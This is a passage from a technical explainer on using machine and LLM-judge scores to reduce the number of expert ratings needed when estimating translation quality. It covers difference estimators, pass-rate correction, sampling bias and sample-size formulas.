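A λ of 1 gives the plain difference estimator, and a λ of 0 ignores the program. Here are the margins with 200 expert scores and 10,000 machine scores:

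| Correlation r | Margin, plain | Margin, weighted | Expert scores needed alone for the weighted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1,740 |
| 0.875 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 265 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 219 |
| 0 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 200 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule of thumb. If the program has scored far more texts than the experts have, its scores reduce the number of expert scores needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between machine and expert scores. Even a correlation of 0.7 reduces the number by only about 49%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by about 9%. The paper also shows that no other unbiased method can achieve a larger reduction from the same machine scores, except by rescaling them first. Rescaling helps if the relation between machine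 and expert scores is curved.

*PPI++* describes intervals that "always improve" on those from expert scores alone. This holds for large samples, but the agency has to estimate λ from the expert scores, which is harder when there are few of them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for scores that follow a bell curve, the weighted estimate beats the experts' average only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.24 with 20 expert scores and 0.07 with 200, so the weighted estimate risks doing worse mainly in very small samples.

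Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow if the same expert scores determine both λ and the estimate. A standard solution is to split the expert scores in half, calculate λ on each half, apply it to the other half, and average the two estimates. With this split, the correlation must be a little higher for the program to help, at least 0.35 with 20 expert scores and 0.10 with 200.

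### Savings that researchers have measured

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 judgements from crowd workers on news summaries and answers to questions. Combining them with metrics such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%. The metrics were weak, but the noise in the human ratings also limited the savings. Let γ be the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the texts' true quality, and ρ the correlation between the program's scores and true quality. The share of ratings still needed is

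(1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ)

For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect program would have saved only half the ratings. When workers corrected the summaries instead, and the researchers counted the corrections, γ fell to 0.36, so a perfect program could have cut the number of summaries to correct by 74%. But correcting a summary cost about $0.40 and rating one about $0.15, so switching would save money only with an almost perfect program.

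Gao and colleagues measured the savings on six sets of WMT data. They wanted to estimate the difference between two translation systems, so the saving depends on the correlation between the differences in expert scores and the differences in machine scores on the same texts. The table shows the saving for the metric that did best on each set. The last column is the square of that metric's average correlation with the experts within single systems, which is roughly the saving when estimating one system's average.

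| Data | Best metric | Saved, comparing two systems | BLEU, comparing two systems | Best metric, one system's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% | 29% |
| 2022, English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% | 21% |
| 2022, Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 32% |
| 2023, English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 2023, Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% | 17% |
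| 2024, Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 32% |

These savings are modest, and a simpler step, having experts score both systems on the same texts, often saves more. In the 2022 data, scoring the systems on different texts raises the variance of the estimated difference by 102% to 167% on average, so using the same texts at least halves the number of expert scores needed, whichever metric the checker uses. In the 2023 data, the variance rises by only 11% to 12%.

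Current LLM judges probably save more. The best ones in WMT's 2026 contest had a Pairwise Difference Pearson of about 0.74, while the highest values in Gao and colleagues' data were between 0.35 and 0.60. The languages and annotation methods differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Savings are still small where people's preferences are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, chose the same answer as a person in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If there are no ties and each side wins half the time, that agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people and use the judge's verdicts only there.

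### Correcting a pass rate

Many LLM judges only pass or fail a text, and the agency reports the share that passed. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the texts that experts consider good and 40% of those they consider bad, and it passes 75% of a batch. If g is the share of good texts, the passes come from two groups:

0.75 = 0.90 × g + 0.40 × (1 − g)

This gives 0.35 = 0.50 × g, so 70% of the texts are good. In general, with p for the overall pass rate, a for the pass rate of good texts and b for that of bad ones,

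g = (p − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Without the correction, the judge's pass rate in the example is too high when fewer than 80% of the texts are good and too low when more are. The pass rate also changes by only half as much as the share of good texts, so if that share rises by 10 points, the pass rate rises by 5.

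The agency has to estimate a and b from expert labels, and small errors in them matter. Suppose the experts labelled 200 random texts and found 140 good and 60 bad. With only 60 bad texts, the true value of b could be anywhere from about 28% to 52%, which by itself would put the share of good texts anywhere between 61% and 76%. The full formula for the variance of g is

[p(1 − p)/N + g² × a(1 − a)/n_good + (1 − g)² × b(1 − b)/n_bad] / (a − b)²

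where N is the number of texts the judge has labelled. With 10,000 such texts, the margin is 10.3 points. If the agency treated a and b as known exactly, it would report a margin of 1.7. Dividing by (a − b)² also makes the estimate very unstable for a poor judge. If a judge passes 90% of good texts and 80% of bad ones, an error of one point in the overall pass rate moves the estimate by 10 points.

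With the same 200 labels, the agency could also count a good text as 1 and a bad one as 0, and the difference estimator would work as before.

| Method | Estimated share of good texts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 75% | ±0.8 |
| Correction for error rates | 70% | ±10.3 |
| Experts' 200 labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 |
| Difference estimator | 70% | ±6.1 |
| Difference estimator, weighted | 70% | ±5.4 |

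The correction for error rates does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better. If the judge is equally good at recognising good and bad texts, it has to be right about 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, when half the texts are good. If 90% are good, as is common with good translation engines, it has to be right about 93% of the time. They tested judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

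Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is a special case. In their example the judge passes 30% of all texts and also 30% of the bad ones, so the estimated share of good texts is zero and about half the interval is cut off because a share can't be negative. For a judge with the same error rates that passes 70% of all texts, the formula gives about 540 labels, split equally between good and bad texts.

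### Where the expert sample has to come from

All of these margins depend on the experts scoring a random sample of the texts whose average quality the agency wants to know. If the scored texts come from somewhere else, the estimate can be far off without its interval being any wider.

Suppose the 200 expert scores come from news articles, where the gap is −6 points, but the 10,000 texts are patient leaflets, where the program scores 20 points too high. The machine average is 82, so the agency reports 76, give or take 1.4, when the true average is 62. Real errors can be even larger. For the two badly translated passages of Galen's drug recipes, correcting COMET's scores with the gap measured on the other recipes would have put the average about 52 points too high.

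A change in the share of good texts can bias the estimate even if the judge behaves as before. Suppose the agency reuses 200 labels from an older batch in which 90% of the texts were good, but only 70% are good in the new one. The judge still passes 90% of good texts and 40% of bad ones.

| Method | Estimated share of good texts (true share 70%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' old labels alone | 90% |
| Difference estimator, weighted | 87% |
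| Difference estimator | 80% |
| Correction for error rates | 70% |

Weighting makes things worse here because it keeps the estimate closer to the old labels. The correction for error rates is right on average because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge mislabels good and bad texts. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations, so they prefer the method. But it is less precise, and the margin here is 14 points because the old batch contained only 20 bad texts.

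Its advantage also disappears if the judge's error rates change, as they may in a new domain. Suppose half the leaflets are good, and the judge now passes 95% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. It then passes 82.5% of all leaflets, and the formula, using the old error rates, gives an estimate of 85% good instead of 50%.

The judge's error rates can also differ between translation engines. Suppose two engines both produce 70% good texts, but the second engine's mistakes are more fluent, so the judge passes 50% of its bad texts instead of 40%. The second engine's pass rate is 78%, and correcting it with the first engine's error rates gives 76%, so it wrongly appears 6 points better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. It advises against sharing one set of labels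 between models unless there is evidence that the judge treats them alike.

A random sample can give some texts a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the agency knows the chances. Suppose the program flags 2,000 of the 10,000 texts, and experts score 100 flagged texts and 100 others. If the average gaps are −14 and −4, a simple average gives −9, which is wrong because flagged texts make up half the sample but only a fifth of the batch. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives the correct gap, 0.2 × (−14) + 0.8 × (−4) = −6. Weighting can't correct a sample in which some texts had no chance of selection, such as one made up only of texts that clients complained about.

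The agency must also settle on the program and its prompt before it looks at the expert scores. If it rewrites the prompt until the program agrees with those 200 scores, the gap between machine and expert scores will be smaller on those texts than on the other 9,800. The agency also should not use early results to decide which texts the experts score next, unless it uses a method designed for that. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results don't influence this choice.

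### How many expert scores to buy

The calculation starts from the margin m that the agency can accept. With s_e for the standard deviation of the experts' scores, the number of scores needed without a program is

n_alone = (1.96 × s_e / m)²

Multiplying by (1 − r²) gives the number needed with the program. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a fuller formula that allows for a limited number of machine scores. With N for all the texts that the program has scored, including those that the experts score,

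n = N × (1 − r²) / (N/n_alone − r²)

In one of Kim's examples, r² is 0.70 and experts alone would need to rate 200 texts. With 2,000 machine ratings, 65 expert ratings are enough, but at least 60 are needed however many texts the program rates.

For 10,000 machine scores and a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives these numbers:

| Margin | Experts alone | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
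| ±1 | 1,537 | 1,199 | 848 | 334 |
| ±2 | 385 | 291 | 200 | 76 |
| ±3 | 171 | 129 | 88 | 33 |

For a margin of 2 points and a correlation of 0.7, the program saves 185 expert scores, or nearly 20 hours of work at the pace of the unhurried translators who used RATE. Even with the program, halving the margin takes about four times as many scores, so it helps to choose a margin no smaller than the decision requires. For pass-or-fail labels, s_e is √(g(1 − g)). In the earlier example, a margin of 5 points would take 323 expert labels without the judge and about 234 with it.

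The agency can estimate r and s_e from a pilot of about 50 randomly chosen texts, but it should plan for a lower correlation than the pilot shows. If the correlation on 50 texts is 0.7, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.52, which would raise the number of texts experts need to score for a 2-point margin from 200 to about 280. The pilot scores can count towards the total if the program hasn't changed since.

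Collecting at least 100 expert scores is sensible even where the table shows fewer. The formulas for the margins rely on large samples, and Gao and colleagues found that with few expert scores, the standard test based on these formulas can too often report differences that don't exist. They recommend a permutation test in such cases. An agency that wants separate figures for contracts and leaflets, or for two languages, needs the full number of expert scores for each.

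If the program follows the experts much better on some kinds of text than on others, the agency can have experts score more of the texts where it does badly. Kim calculates that this saves up to 12.9% of the expert ratings when r² is 0.8 for one kind of text and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. For most agencies, these savings are too small to justify giving up the simplicity of an ordinary random sample.

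An agency that reports quality every month needs new expert scores every month, because the gap between machine and expert scores may have changed. If each monthly figure has a margin of 2 points, the difference between two months has a margin of about 2.8, so a drop from 76 to 74 could easily be chance. If the pilot shows a correlation below about 0.3 between machine and expert scores, using the machine scores reduces the number of expert scores needed by less than a tenth, and the agency may as well report the experts' average with its own interval.
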